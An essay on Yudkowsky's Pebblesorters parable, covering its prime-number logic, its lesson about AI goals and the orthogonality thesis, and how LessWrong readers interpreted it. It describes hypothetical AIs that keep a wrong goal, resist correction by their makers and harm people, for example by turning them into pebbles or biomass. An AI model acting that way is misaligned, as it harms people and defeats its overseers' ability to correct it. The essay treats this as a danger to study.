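# Why parables about AI alignment can fail readers who lack the background

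## The pebble-sorting story and the ideas behind it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. It matters most for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, because people might be unable to correct it once it was running. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm summarised the usual worry that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that humans could not stop it from achieving its goals, with possibly disastrous results if those goals differed from ours.

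The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good values. This contradicts a common first answer, that such a clever mind would know better. The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where moving along one of two perpendicular lines takes you no distance along the other.

Much of the early popular writing on these questions came from the rationalist community, the readers and writers who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from the late 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its most influential author, often explained alignment (which he then called "Friendly AI") through parables, short invented stories whose events stand for something else. A parable is quicker to read than an argument and easier to remember, but readers have to work out what its events represent. Those who don't know the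 ideas above may reach a different meaning or none. Yudkowsky's tale of a species that sorts pebbles is a good case to study because he surrounded it with essays that state his views directly.

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* appeared on Overcoming Bias on 10 August 2008, late in a long series about metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral words mean and what could make a moral judgement true. *Metaethics Sequence*, his index of the series, lists the story thirtieth of 38 posts, most of them from that June, July and August. He wrote these posts for people following the series. *The Meaning of Right*, which set out his own theory twelve days before the story, begins with a warning: "if you start here, I accept no responsibility for any resulting confusion". In the later book that includes the story, it is the fifth chapter of the part called *Value Theory*,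 so it follows four chapters in that part instead of the 29 posts that preceded it in the series.

### The story

The Pebblesorters care about sorting pebbles into correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones, but they cannot explain what makes a heap correct. Their philosophers all hold that eating, mating and trade are justified only because they help with sorting. Yudkowsky doesn't settle why they care about sorting. The cause may have been runaway sexual selection, in which a useless trait spreads because mates happen to like it. Or more powerful minds may have made the species as a work of art and then abandoned it.

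What the Pebblesorters fight about is which heaps are correct. Their early heaps were small, with 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago the Great Leader Biko made a heap of 91, proclaimed it correct, and had legions of imitators. Over several centuries the best educated came to feel that 91 was wrong, and in the end the Pebblesorters scattered every such heap, including Biko's original, which consisted of 91 gemstones, each of a different type and colour. Much later two countries, Y'ha-nthlei and Y'not'ha-nthlei, fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. It ended when a philosopher called At'gra'len'ley put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. Both sides found this unanswerable. (In the 2008 text it is the philosopher's own country that reluctantly gives way. In the book version the enemy does, which makes better sense.)

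Since the war, governments have avoided taking a position on large heaps. A school of cynics, the Heap Relativists, has concluded that pebble-sorting makes no progress. They argue that opinion changes at random and that each age thinks itself advanced because it condemns the ages that differ from it. Opponents answer "But… 13!", and the Relativists reply that finding this persuasive is just another convention.

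The Pebblesorters are now close to building AI that can improve itself. The Heap Relativists object that an AI would not belong to the species *Pebblesorter sapiens* and might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. They say nobody should build one without strapping bombs to the computers to force it to make heaps of 7 instead.

Most Pebblesorters think this is ridiculous, because they can't see how something with a brain the size of a planet could believe in a heap of 8. They imagine that Biko himself had built a self-improving AI and given it a utility function (the formula by which it scores outcomes and chooses between actions) that told it to create as many heaps of 91 as possible. Once the AI became smart enough, they say, it would surely notice that the formula was incorrect and rewrite its own code to favour 101 or 103. They argue that an AI too stupid to notice the mistake would also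 be too stupid to be dangerous.

So they keep throwing algorithms together at random on big computers until some kind of intelligence emerges. They feel that history supports them, because richer and better educated civilisations have tended to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. The Pebpanzees, their nearest evolutionary cousins, make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a stupid heap of 9, and fish make no heaps at all. The story ends with the lines "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps. Why would that trend break?"

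### The arithmetic

A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. You can lay out a prime number of pebbles in a single line but never in a full rectangle of several rows. The word "prime" never appears in the story, nor does any hint that the numbers follow a rule. But 2, 3, 7, 13, 19, 23, 29, 101 and 103 are all prime, and the heaps that the Pebblesorters reject or come to reject are not: 8 = 2 × 4, 9 = 3 × 3, 91 = 7 × 13 and 1957 = 19 × 103.

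Biko's mistake is easy to make. The number 91 is odd, it does not end in 5, and its digits add up to 10, so 3 does not divide it either. The smallest number above 1 that does is 7. "But… 13!" completely refutes the claim that 91 went out of fashion, for anyone who can see that seven rows of thirteen pebbles use up the heap. The factors of 1957 are harder to find, because 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 all fail before you reach 19, which goes in exactly 103 times.

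At'gra'len'ley's two heaps are those two factors, and putting them side by side amounts to a proof that 1957 is not prime. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a 2012 reposting of the story for discussion on LessWrong, pointed out that it takes one multiplication to check that 19 × 103 makes 1957, but finding the two numbers is hard. This is how two nations could fight over a heap and then agree as soon as they saw the factors. Pebblesorters recognise primes by intuition, which weakens as the heaps grow, and they have no written rule to fall back on.

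Much of the story's meaning depends on whether the reader notices that the correct heaps are prime. Because 91 is composite, the heap was already incorrect when Biko built it, and the people who scattered it had learned something. A reader who misses the primes sees only a species that liked one number and later stopped liking it, so the Heap Relativists look like the only sensible people in the story.

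### What the pieces stand for

Yudkowsky did not attach a key to the parable. His essays from the same months make most of the identifications fairly safe.

| In the story | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect heaps | Acts and outcomes that people judge right or wrong |
| Primality | The standard behind those judgements, which people apply without being able to write it down |
| Biko's heaps of 91 | Moral errors that a whole society once shared |
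| The heaps of 103 and 19 | A moral argument that works because it appeals to a standard the listener already has |
| Heap Relativists | People who think moral opinion only drifts |
| The confident majority | People who expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to find true morality and follow it |
| Biko's imagined AI | An AI with the wrong goal in its code |
| The actual AI project | Researchers who build powerful AI without knowing how to choose its goals |

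The human counterpart to the heaps of 91 is slavery. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky calls its abolition his archetypal example of people changing their minds about what has value, and he notes that we now think our ancestors were mistaken. The reckless AI project matches a prediction he made later in 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that the first AI to improve itself rapidly would by default be an unfriendly one built by "researchers with shallow insights".

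Only the Heap Relativists see, correctly, that an AI might build heaps of 8. But they also believe that a heap of 8 would be no more wrong than a heap of 7, and Yudkowsky sides against them with the majority, who can recognize an incorrect heap. No character therefore holds Yudkowsky's view. Readers have to take the warning from the Relativists and the belief in correctness from the people who laugh at them, and combine the two on their own.

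Primality is also much simpler than the human standard it represents. A human outsider can state the Pebblesorters' standard in one line. Yudkowsky describes the human standard, which nobody can write out in full, as a "huge blob of a computation" that covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other questions, together with all the arguments that would change a person's mind on hearing them. One commenter on the 2012 reposting thought that heap sizes with no pattern would have distracted readers less. Another replied that the pattern is the point, since the Pebblesorters' judgements follow a rule they do not know, and our judgements also follow a rule we do not know.

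### What Yudkowsky meant by it

Yudkowsky used the story to argue that "right" names a fixed standard that humans use but cannot fully state. He also meant it to show that intelligence alone will not lead a machine to adopt that standard.

*The Meaning of Right* contains what looks like a first sketch of the Pebblesorters. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that automatically perceives the remainder when you divide a number of objects by five. To this mind, 17 objects would have the same look as 2, even if it could not count and had never heard of division. It might wrongly suppose that this look was a physical property of the objects, like electric charge, but its statements about which groups share the look would still be true or false. Yudkowsky argues that moral judgement works the same way. To test what "fixed" means, he imagines being slipped a pill that makes him want to kill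 people. He says killing people would still not be right, because "right" refers to a particular standard and not to whatever he wants at the time. Similarly, 91 was still divisible by 7, however much Biko's followers wanted heaps of that size.

In the post immediately after the story, Yudkowsky answers a philosopher who had suggested that, on Yudkowsky's view, nobody could ever be mistaken about their own morality. He replies that this would follow only if a morality were a flat list of verdicts. He compares it to a very short computer program with an enormous output. Its owner can be wrong about what it will produce because they don't know the facts, their concepts are muddled, or an influence they would reject has affected their reasoning. In this sense, a person can misjudge their own values for a lifetime, and the Pebblesorters did so collectively for centuries.

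Four days after the story, Yudkowsky returned to the Pebblesorters to head off the conclusion that human morals must be as arbitrary as theirs. He gave them their own moral words. Splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is "p-right", and it is something one "p-should" do. Humans can agree that the split is p-right, and Pebblesorters can agree that it is not right, without contradicting each other, because the two words refer to different standards. He then denied being any kind of moral relativist and insisted that humans really are better than Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient lives. Whether this escapes relativism is open to argument. Yudkowsky himself says that a Pebblesorter could make the same speech about being p-better, and several of his readers thought this symmetry showed that his view was relativist after all. But the passage makes clear that he did not intend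 the story as a case for relativism.

When Biko's machine is supposed to reform, it considers whether to rewrite its goal so that it builds heaps of 101. It can compare the results only by counting heaps of 91. It predicts that the rewritten version of itself would build very few of those, so it leaves the goal alone. Greater intelligence makes the prediction more accurate but doesn't change the measure. The machine may work out what primes are and exactly which heaps would please the Pebblesorters, and it will still make heaps of 91.

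In *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay that links back to the story, Yudkowsky has a human make the Pebblesorters' argument. If a supermind had a worthless goal, this person asks, "wouldn't it just notice that its utility function was wrong, and rewrite it?" Yudkowsky answers that human values exist in human brains, where evolution put them, and will not appear from nowhere to override the goals of a machine that lacks them. His standard example of such a machine is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

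This also explains the trend that comforts the Pebblesorters. The trend is real, but every heap-building creature in their sample is a Pebblesorter or a close relation, and so already has the urge to build correct heaps. Intelligence made them better at acting on that urge, but the urge came from something else. A machine assembled from random algorithms lies outside the sample.

The argument assumes that a mind can understand a moral truth completely and remain unmoved by it. Some philosophers deny this, and the parable gives them no reason to change their minds. It only makes the denial look silly by applying it to pebbles. Yudkowsky defends the premise elsewhere in the series by claiming that the range of possible minds is too wide for any argument to persuade them all. He also didn't think that an AI's goals would necessarily stay fixed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he expected a haphazardly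 self-improving AI to undergo "value drift", which would change its goal without steering it towards anything its makers wanted.

The rationalist community's own short description of the story covers only its point about values. The LessWrong wiki's one-line summary, which the 2012 reposting reproduces, describes a parable about an imaginary society whose members "don't understand what their values actually are". It doesn't mention AI, although the last third of the story is almost entirely about AI.

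### The irony

Yudkowsky tells that last third from the Pebblesorters' point of view. No narrator corrects them, no AI is switched on, and nothing goes wrong. The text ends on their rhetorical question. (Rational Animations kept this approach in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps: The Animation* (2023), reading the story word for word and asking viewers who understand it not to spoil it for others.) The reader therefore has to recognize "Reassured by such common sense" as a joke, which requires already knowing, or working out on the spot, why Biko's machine would never rewrite itself. A reader who thinks it would has no reason to doubt the narration, and will take the Pebblesorters' question as a fair one whose answer is that the trend will continue.

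A reader may see that no law obliges a computer to care about pebbles, yet conclude only that the Pebblesorters are foolish, which is true but has no bearing on us. To understand the parable, this reader must also notice that "surely a superintelligence would see that heaps of 8 are wrong" is the same thought as "surely a superintelligence would see that cruelty is wrong". The similarity is hard to see because cruelty obviously matters to humans, while sorting pebbles seems pointless. Yudkowsky himself took time to see it. In *The Meaning of Right* he recalls that in his youth he was ready to obey an external, objective morality as soon as he discovered one, and meanwhile doubted even the value of happiness.

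In *Value is Fragile* he uses the example of boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, which most people would never think of as peculiar to humans. He thinks most advanced minds would not get bored. They would explore for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found forever. But he allows that to see this, a reader must know the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means, understand how natural selection turned means into ends, and be familiar with how AI programs trade off exploring against exploiting. He calls this "a lot of background knowledge."

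## What readers took from the pebble story

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how people understand the Pebblesorters. The closest evidence is the comment thread under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, which began in August 2008 and was still growing after the animated version came out in January 2023. Readers there often said what they thought the story meant, and others argued with them.

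These comments are poor data. They come only from readers who chose to comment, so counting them would tell you little about how common a reading is in general. Nobody asked the commenters what they already knew about AI or moral philosophy, so we have to guess from what they wrote. But many of the early commenters had been following Yudkowsky's series on metaethics, which made them about as well prepared as any audience the story has had, and they still disagreed about what it meant. One reader asked, "did we all understand this parable in the same way?", and doubted it.

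### The warning about AI

One of the first comments was "I get it now. Brilliant," but its writer didn't explain what there was to get. Allan Crossman found the story far more forceful than the earlier posts, and took it to mean that it is "positively dangerous to believe in an objective account of morality" when building an AI, because someone who believes in one would expect a clever enough machine to discover the correct morality and so wouldn't bother to program it in.

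This reading is close to what Yudkowsky meant the parable to show, as far as his own statements establish it, but it identifies the wrong belief as the mistake. The Pebblesorters' mistake was to assume that any intelligent machine would see what was correct and act on it. Crossman thought that morality might well have an objective basis but had never supposed that every mind would find it, and someone who holds both views is in no danger of repeating that mistake.

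Scott Alexander, then blogging as Yvain, posted the most complete reading. He wrote that our moral system's verdicts are no more arbitrary than the statement that some number is prime. A smart AI could follow that system at least as well as we do, just as the Pebblesorters' AI might discover primes and settle the dispute over 1957 for good, but it would have to want to. If its makers told it only to do whatever seemed right, it would probably do nothing or fail spectacularly. He thought the Pebblesorters' best option was something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on that.

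Even Yvain's reading includes a claim that Yudkowsky rejects, that the human race's choice of moral system is "relative, arbitrary, and meaningless". Another reader objected that it is arbitrary only in the sense that preferring life to death is arbitrary. Yvain replied that nearly everyone would rather live in a utopia than be turned into paperclips, but that an AI without that preference could not prove it correct. Yudkowsky would agree about the AI but object to the word "arbitrary".

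Other readers connected the story to AI more loosely. One, who began "Assuming I understood this correctly", supposed that an AI might find our morality as arbitrary as we find heap sizes and "turn us into biomass for its nano-furnace". Another recalled the physicist Frank Tipler's analogy that the smartest man in Europe in the year 1000, if told about modern technology, would predict that every city would build a mile-high cathedral. The commenter concluded that we shouldn't assume an AI will share our priorities. That is true, but this reading makes the story a lesson about forecasting and leaves out the danger.

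Some readers worried about a Pebblesorter AI that worked perfectly. One of them wrote a sequel in which a brilliant researcher extracts the rule behind all Pebblesorter judgements and builds a machine to carry it out. The machine then converts the Pebblesorters into pebbles. The last survivor is a Heap Relativist, who achieves enlightenment while becoming part of a heap of 300007. The danger in the original story is a machine with the wrong goal, but the sequel's machine has exactly the goal its makers wanted. Another commenter pointed out that the joke doesn't fully apply to humans, because humans value humans, among other things, while Pebblesorters value only heaps.

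### Relativism and other lessons

Yudkowsky wrote the Heap Relativists as half right at best, but some early readers sided with them. "This seems to imply that the relativists are right", one commenter wrote, adding that of course there is no right way to sort pebbles. One of the most recent commenters liked the story's "subtle reminder that morals and values are relative." This reading comes easily because anyone outside the species will think its heaps pointless. Another reader asked why, in that case, the moral wasn't that "pursuing subjective intuitions about correctness" is futile. A follower of the series answered that those intuitions are all we have, and that "You can't unwind past your own intuitions." A third person objected that our understanding of physics had once been just as limited and "We got better."

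Yudkowsky denied being a moral relativist, but readers of the 2012 reposting were less sure. When one of them said that Yudkowsky was not a relativist, another replied that this was technically true but mostly showed how bad the label is. In practice, this reader thought, Yudkowsky's beliefs were closer to those of a naive philosophy student who professes relativism than to those of one who professes the opposite. So a reader who came away a relativist had picked up a view that Yudkowsky rejects, but that some of his well-informed readers thought was nearly his own.

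A commenter called Unknown thought the story proved Yudkowsky wrong about AI. Unknown argued that a superintelligence would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, even if they couldn't see it themselves. If they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. In the same way, Unknown thought, anyone who builds an AI able to talk with people will give it a morality like ours "without even trying."

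The commenter with the best reply used Unknown as the counterexample, asking whether Unknown, who could tell that a heap of 8 was incorrect, would now devote a lifetime to sorting pebbles. The commenter added that nobody expects a superintelligence to be ignorant of what we want, and wrote, "The problem is that it might not care."

Four years later, under the reposting, another commenter took up Unknown's comment and imagined a debate over whether to switch on a Pebblesorter AI. An elder insists that it must make correct heaps because correctness is easy to see. You agree that it will, but because a powerful pattern-finder could hardly miss anything as basic as primes. You may be justified in turning the machine on, but the elder isn't, because the elder doesn't know what a prime is. The commenter said that we are in the elder's position with human morality. A further reply objected that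 this conceded too much, because even if you know that the machine will work out the rule, you don't know that it will follow it.

Several readers took away a general lesson about rules that people follow without being able to state them. One noted that the Pebblesorters would have done better to find the pattern and apply it to the large heaps than to fight over conflicting intuitions. They could also have programmed it into the AI instead of hoping that its intuitions would match theirs. Another reader called the story "one sneaky parable", full of emotional hooks such as the pleasure of feeling superior to the Pebblesorters. This reader took it to be about the effort people put into approximating "strongly felt patterns" before they understand them, and guessed that learning about primes would leave many Pebblesorters feeling that life had no point. Someone else thought they would be delighted,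 because they could calculate the answer instead of fighting. None of this contradicts Yudkowsky, but AI is a side issue in the second reader's interpretation.

A few readers took the story as a reason to give up human values. One had already wondered why a "Friendly" AI had to be friendly to human interests in particular, and concluded that human ambitions amount to little more than piling up pebbles. This commenter suggested that our only purpose might be to bring about the next stage of intelligence and then disappear, and asked whether Yudkowsky, stranded among Neanderthals, would have a duty to preserve their way of life. The commenter thought it more rational to forget about friendliness and "just build AGI as quickly as possible" (an AI with the full range of human abilities), which is what the Pebblesorters were doing when the story ended. Other readers answered that the universe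 does not care what happens and that "better" means better by our standards, which one of them called the point of the whole series.

Another commenter asked whether the threat to our values meant that "we should abandon our values", then argued that some of them would survive. The commenter reasoned that superintelligences must be creative and that creativity seems to go with a capacity for boredom, so superintelligences would probably value diversity. In his essay on value, Yudkowsky uses boredom to argue the opposite.

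Some readers were puzzled. "I am not quite sure what this story is getting at", wrote ShardPhoenix, who guessed it meant that we must understand how human morality works at a basic level before we can be sure of programming an AI to follow it. That is a good answer, but ShardPhoenix added, "I may be interpreting this entirely wrongly." A much shorter comment reads "Metaphor of what is it?"

### Who noticed the primes

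ShardPhoenix mentioned in passing in a comment that the correct heaps were prime, which was news to at least one other reader. Another had not noticed at first that 1957 is 19 × 103 ("but I wasn't looking for a pattern"), yet found it strange that the Pebblesorters hadn't noticed. The reader who explained how the Pebblesorters could have programmed the pattern into their AI admitted that this lesson "went right over my head at first." More readers surely missed the pattern than said so, because those who never noticed the primes would not have known they had missed anything.

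The reader who learned about the primes from ShardPhoenix wrote, "Somehow I feel as if this supports Eliezer's point". This reader had probably gone through the story accepting that 23 was correct and 91 was not, without knowing why, just as the Pebblesorters do. If so, missing the primes gave the reader a direct experience of Yudkowsky's claim about morality. But the experience didn't help until someone else pointed it out, and even then the reader couldn't explain how the story supported the claim.

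A reader who believes the heap sizes are random can still grasp half of the story's point, that a machine might not share its makers' values. The commenter who worried about the nano-furnace never mentioned primes. But a reader who misses the primes will find it much harder to see the other half, that the Pebblesorters could be wrong about 91.

Readers who did see the primes had learned the standard well enough to join in and argue from it. One proposed 42 as the correct heap, another answered "But 21!", and a third answered "But 7!" Somebody then observed that 21 was an even more compelling argument because it is itself an incorrect heap. Another reader even reported "genuine horror and revulsion" at the thought of an AI making heaps of 8, because 2 divides it.

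Noticing the primes also gave readers objections. Unknown's argument depends on it, as does ShardPhoenix's complaint that the analogy is strained because human morality is so much more complicated than "prime numbers = good".

Another objection was that the Pebblesorters had computers and algorithms but had not worked out what their heaps had in common. One reader found this weird and said it "messed with my suspension of disbelief for a bit." Somebody replied that readers could not have noticed a more complicated pattern. The first reader accepted that this explained the flaw but said it was still a flaw. A third commenter disagreed, saying that the story is a thought experiment and "doesn't have to be plausible," and compared the objection to complaining that the trolley problem is unrealistic. This commenter thought a completely believable story would have failed because readers would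 have focused on the story instead of the ideas.

The defence works logically, because an argument about what follows from a standard does not require that such a species could exist. It helps readers less, because they still have to decide whether the computers matter to the story's meaning, and they could reasonably take them as a clue that the Pebblesorters are stupid. If stupidity were the only problem, better mathematics would fix it and the lesson for us would be to think harder, but Yudkowsky's lesson about AI is that thinking harder doesn't supply a goal.

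### Missing the point or rejecting it

Readers who cannot say what Yudkowsky was arguing have missed the point, but their comments can look like those of readers who understood his argument and rejected it as false, particularly when the comments are short.

One commenter summarised the parable accurately before rejecting part of it. In this summary, the Pebblesorters agree that prime heaps are correct, but they are too unreflective to realise that this is their test and too bad at mathematics to apply it to large numbers. If they were smarter, their disagreements would go away. The commenter objected that "with human beings the moral disagreements are fundamental", with no shared standard to discover. Another reader doubted the parable's relevance because nobody has ever ended a human moral dispute the way At'gra'len'ley ended the war over 1957, and because human motives are "godshatter",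 Yudkowsky's word for the jumble of separate desires that evolution left us with. These objections count against Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means, but they do nothing to make an AI safer. If humans have no common standard, it is even harder to say which goal to give an AI.

Readers also rejected the half of the story about AI. In the spring of 2013, a LessWrong thread for newcomers to introduce themselves turned into a long argument about the Pebblesorters. One participant recalled thinking, "silly pebble-sorters, their values are so arbitrary and ultimately futile", then recognised that this was an outsider's view and that a Pebblesorter would find sorting perfectly natural. Their opponent disagreed, arguing that rational Pebblesorters who could find no good reason for sorting would see that it was silly, just as people collect stamps for years and then decide that it was pointless.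 The opponent also argued that most rational agents would be able to revise their values and would therefore converge on the same ethics.

This person understood the orthogonality thesis and thought it was false. But the stamp example is weaker than it looks. People usually give up stamp collecting because they care more about something else, but the Pebblesorters have nothing else to care about. They justify even eating by its usefulness for sorting.

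Sometimes even the commenter cannot tell at the time whether they disagree with the story or have misunderstood it. One reader objected that the story was "a bit of a straw man", because the Pebblesorters give no reasons for sorting while people who work on morality try hard to give reasons. The same comment said that Pebblesorters could never build a friendly AI, since any machine that followed their morality would kill them. This reads like considered disagreement, but when somebody asked about it later, the commenter advised them to keep reading the series and said the comment dated from a time of "some confusions which are now dissolved." This is the only before-and-after case in the thread, and it suggests that the surrounding essays made a difference. However, it is one person's account, and "dissolved" may mean only that the commenter had come to agree with the essays.

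Some commenters showed, through their vocabulary or by explaining the series to others, that they had followed the earlier posts. They often disagreed with Yudkowsky, but usually about a claim he had actually made. Some later arrivals, and a viewer of the animated version, had the more basic problem of working out what the pebbles stood for at all. The groups don't divide neatly, because ShardPhoenix was an early commenter and Unknown already had a position to defend.

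One reader suggested moving the story from near the end of the series to the beginning, so that people would ask whether morality is arbitrary or a matter of preference before they reached the answers, which would then make more sense. On this view, the parable is there to raise the question, and confusing readers is not a serious problem as long as they keep reading. A commenter called Kaj asked to print a Finnish translation of the whole story in a book on developing technologies, because it "really demonstrates the problem quite well." Kaj planned to cite and summarise many of the other posts, but this was the first that seemed worth including in full. It appeared on pages 190 to 192 of the book.

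### Readers of the whole series

Reading the essays did not cure misreadings of the parable, since people who had read them all still disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant. In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, ChrisHallquist (2013), to whom the series had seemed to make perfect sense, asked LessWrong's readers why so many of them thought it had failed to explain Yudkowsky's views. The two advantages ChrisHallquist could think of having over them were a background in academic philosophy and having already read *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's novella about humans who meet aliens with incompatible moralities.

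The highest-scoring answer, from a user called Ishaan, used the Pebblesorters to explain the confusion. Ishaan read Yudkowsky as using "good" for what humans would approve of on full reflection, which Pebblesorters don't care about at all. Yudkowsky's confused readers use it for whatever a given creature thinks everyone ought to do, and in that sense Pebblesorters do think that prime heaps are good. Ishaan believed that the two sides disagreed about little except the word. If so, some of the relativists who commented on the story had understood the Pebblesorters and were describing them in a different vocabulary.

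But another reader found a gap in Ishaan's explanation. It seemed to imply that if humans had wanted different things, different things would have been good. Yudkowsky rejects this, and he made the point by imagining a pill that makes you want to kill people.

The second-highest score went to Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's research institute, who wrote "I remain confused by Eliezer's metaethics sequence." He could follow the argument that something like objective morality is possible in a physical universe, but he couldn't find an argument that people's values would converge if they had better information and more time to think. He also suspected that knowing the professional vocabulary of philosophy had made Yudkowsky's own terms harder to follow, whereas ChrisHallquist had named a grounding in philosophy as a help. Ishaan told Muehlhauser that he was not confused, but had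 "understood exactly what was meant" and identified a real problem with it.

Someone in the thread set up a poll asking whether people had understood the series. The result surprised ChrisHallquist, who began to wonder whether the complaints had come from "a loud minority". Another reader suggested instead that many people who misunderstand something are unaware of it. A user called Shmi had already asked, "How do you know if you understood it?" and whether there was a set of problems people could test themselves on. The poll recorded only whether readers felt they had understood, and it covered the whole series rather than the parable alone.

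Readers were still finding new interpretations of the Pebblesorters in February 2026, when a LessWrong user posted *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*. The writer argued that what matters most to us is wanting and valuing themselves, while the particular things we want keep changing. The writer asked whether a creature that only ever wanted correct heaps could be sentient and, if so, what would make its goal good. This reading treats the story as a puzzle about minds and doesn't involve AI. The story contains part of a reply, because the Pebblesorters do change. They spent centuries revising their opinion of 91, although their standard for judging it stayed the same.

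Readers voted the post down to a score of −3. The writer was disappointed, less by the votes than because "no one has commented to correct me." Someone then replied but didn't address the argument either, explaining that it is hard to engage with writing that contains "a lot of confusions/errors/disagreements".

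## Inferential distance and why explainers underestimate it

Inferential distance is the number of steps or concepts a listener still needs before an explanation can make sense. The LessWrong wiki illustrates it with the theory of evolution. A physicist who had never heard of it would already understand evidence, natural explanations and Occam's razor (preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well), so you could go straight to the evidence for evolution. Someone with no scientific background would first have to learn what counts as evidence and why some kinds are worth more than others, and that would probably take longer than the conversation.

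Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* in October 2007, ten months before he published the pebble story. He argued that explainers underestimate the distance because humans evolved in conditions where it was nearly always short. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so everyone in a band shared the same background knowledge and almost never had to explain two new concepts at once. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is or why people drink water.

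Yudkowsky thought that in such a band, anyone who made a claim with no obvious support really was a liar or an idiot, and so was anyone who couldn't see what was obvious to you. People still judge each other this way, but now they talk to others who have spent years learning things they haven't. The explainer goes back one step when the listener needs two or more, so each forms a low opinion of the other.

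Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution by saying that it is the simplest explanation. This impresses a physicist, who has learned to value simple explanations from the history of science from Newton to Einstein. Most people find it only mildly interesting. Simplicity has never helped them understand office politics or fix a car, so they decide that the biologist is arrogant and in love with a theory. The biologist, who thinks the reason is decisive, concludes that nonscientists are idiots. Telling people that they lack the background makes things worse, because they find it condescending. Yudkowsky warns that "if you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself," and advises explainers to start from what the audience already knows or accepts and lay out every step from there.

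Yudkowsky's pebble story rightly starts with an object everybody knows. But he left readers to work out most of the steps from pebbles to AI.

### Six steps from the pebbles to AI

To get from the Pebblesorters to Yudkowsky's point about AI, a reader has to grant roughly the following:

1. The heaps stand for human morality, so the story is about us.
2. Our moral judgements feel as obvious to us as "13 is correct" feels to a Pebblesorter, so the feeling doesn't show that every mind would share them.
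3. A machine can know exactly what its makers want without wanting it too.
4. A machine that considers changing its goal will judge the change by the goal it already has.
5. Its makers are unlikely to give it the right goal by luck, and they can't write the right goal down.
6. A machine with the wrong goal could become too powerful for people to correct.

Suppose each reader has a 0.8 chance of accepting each of the argument's six steps, independently of the others. Then 0.8⁶, or about 26% of readers, accept all six. If the chance is 0.95, about 74% do. Nobody has measured these chances, and another writer might divide the argument into four steps or nine. But the arithmetic shows how an author can be right that every step is easy and still lose most of the audience. For 90% of readers to finish, each step would need about a 0.98 chance of being accepted. Making one step certain while the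 others stayed at 0.8 would raise the share of readers who finish only from 26% to 33%.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, because the same knowledge helps with several of them. A reader who grants the third step after reading about AI will probably grant the fourth for the same reason. *Too Many Metaphors*, a LessWrong post on communicating AI safety, gives an example. Its writer had already read the AI researcher Stuart Russell and listened to podcasts with Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky's posts on the orthogonality thesis and a related idea "made immediate sense". If the same readers failed at every step, 80% would finish instead of 26%.

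A mixed audience falls in between. Suppose half the readers are well prepared and accept each step with probability 0.98, while the other half accept each step with probability 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but 89% of the prepared readers finish and only 6% of the others do, so 47% finish overall. About 94% of those who finish are prepared readers. An author who hears mostly from people who understood the story is therefore hearing mostly from people who needed little explanation.

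### The illusion of transparency

Authors could avoid this if they noticed which steps they had skipped. In three more posts from the same week of October 2007, Yudkowsky explained why they don't notice.

*Illusion of Transparency* describes the tendency to think your words are as clear to others as they are to you. Yudkowsky draws on experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar. In one, Mark eats at a restaurant June recommended, then leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous." When Keysar told people the meal had been bad, 59% thought June would hear sarcasm in the message, compared with 3% when he told them it had been good, even though June would hear the same words either way. Keysar also told some people that the meal had been bad but Mark wanted to hide it, and they were no more likely to expect June to hear sarcasm than if the meal had been good. They seem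 to have assumed she would understand whatever Mark wanted her to.

The irony in the last third of the pebble story depends on the same kind of cue, and Yudkowsky, as the story's author, was the person least likely to miss that cue.

Listeners also give misleading feedback. In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky recalls an online chat channel where, in 2002, he kept telling people about Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. One enthusiastic listener often repeated Yudkowsky's phrase that Bayes was "the secret of the universe". When this listener got stuck on a later idea, Yudkowsky kept going back a step until he asked for the probability that a fruit is a banana given that it is yellow. The listener kept confusing this with the probability that a banana is yellow. Yudkowsky had thought he had explained something because the listener could repeat his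 sentences in a slightly different order.

The listener may also fail to notice that an explanation hasn't worked. A commenter on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* described a biochemistry lecture about predicting what a protein does from its resemblance to other proteins. The idea seemed logical, so the commenter imagined how the method would work and fitted the lecturer's remarks to that picture. The commenter realized they had understood almost none of the lecture only when they began to question the details. A teacher replying to *Double Illusion of Transparency* described showing a group of gifted 13-year-olds Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. The students seemed to follow every line until the conclusion, when they cried, "But infinity is infinity!"

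One commenter loved Richard Feynman's popular book *QED* at the age of nine, but was shocked to find, on reading Feynman's lectures years later, that it "hadn't taught me a single bit of physics." Someone replied that the book had taught some physics if it made the lectures even slightly easier to absorb. A parable might similarly prepare a reader for an argument it doesn't convey, but someone would still have to explain the argument.

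In *Explainers shoot high. Aim low!*, Yudkowsky (2007) advises explainers to write for people several grades below their intended audience. He had aimed his own introduction to Bayes's theorem at elementary school pupils and found that undergraduates and professors valued it, though he admits elsewhere that the pupils didn't understand it.

### Experiments on the curse of knowledge

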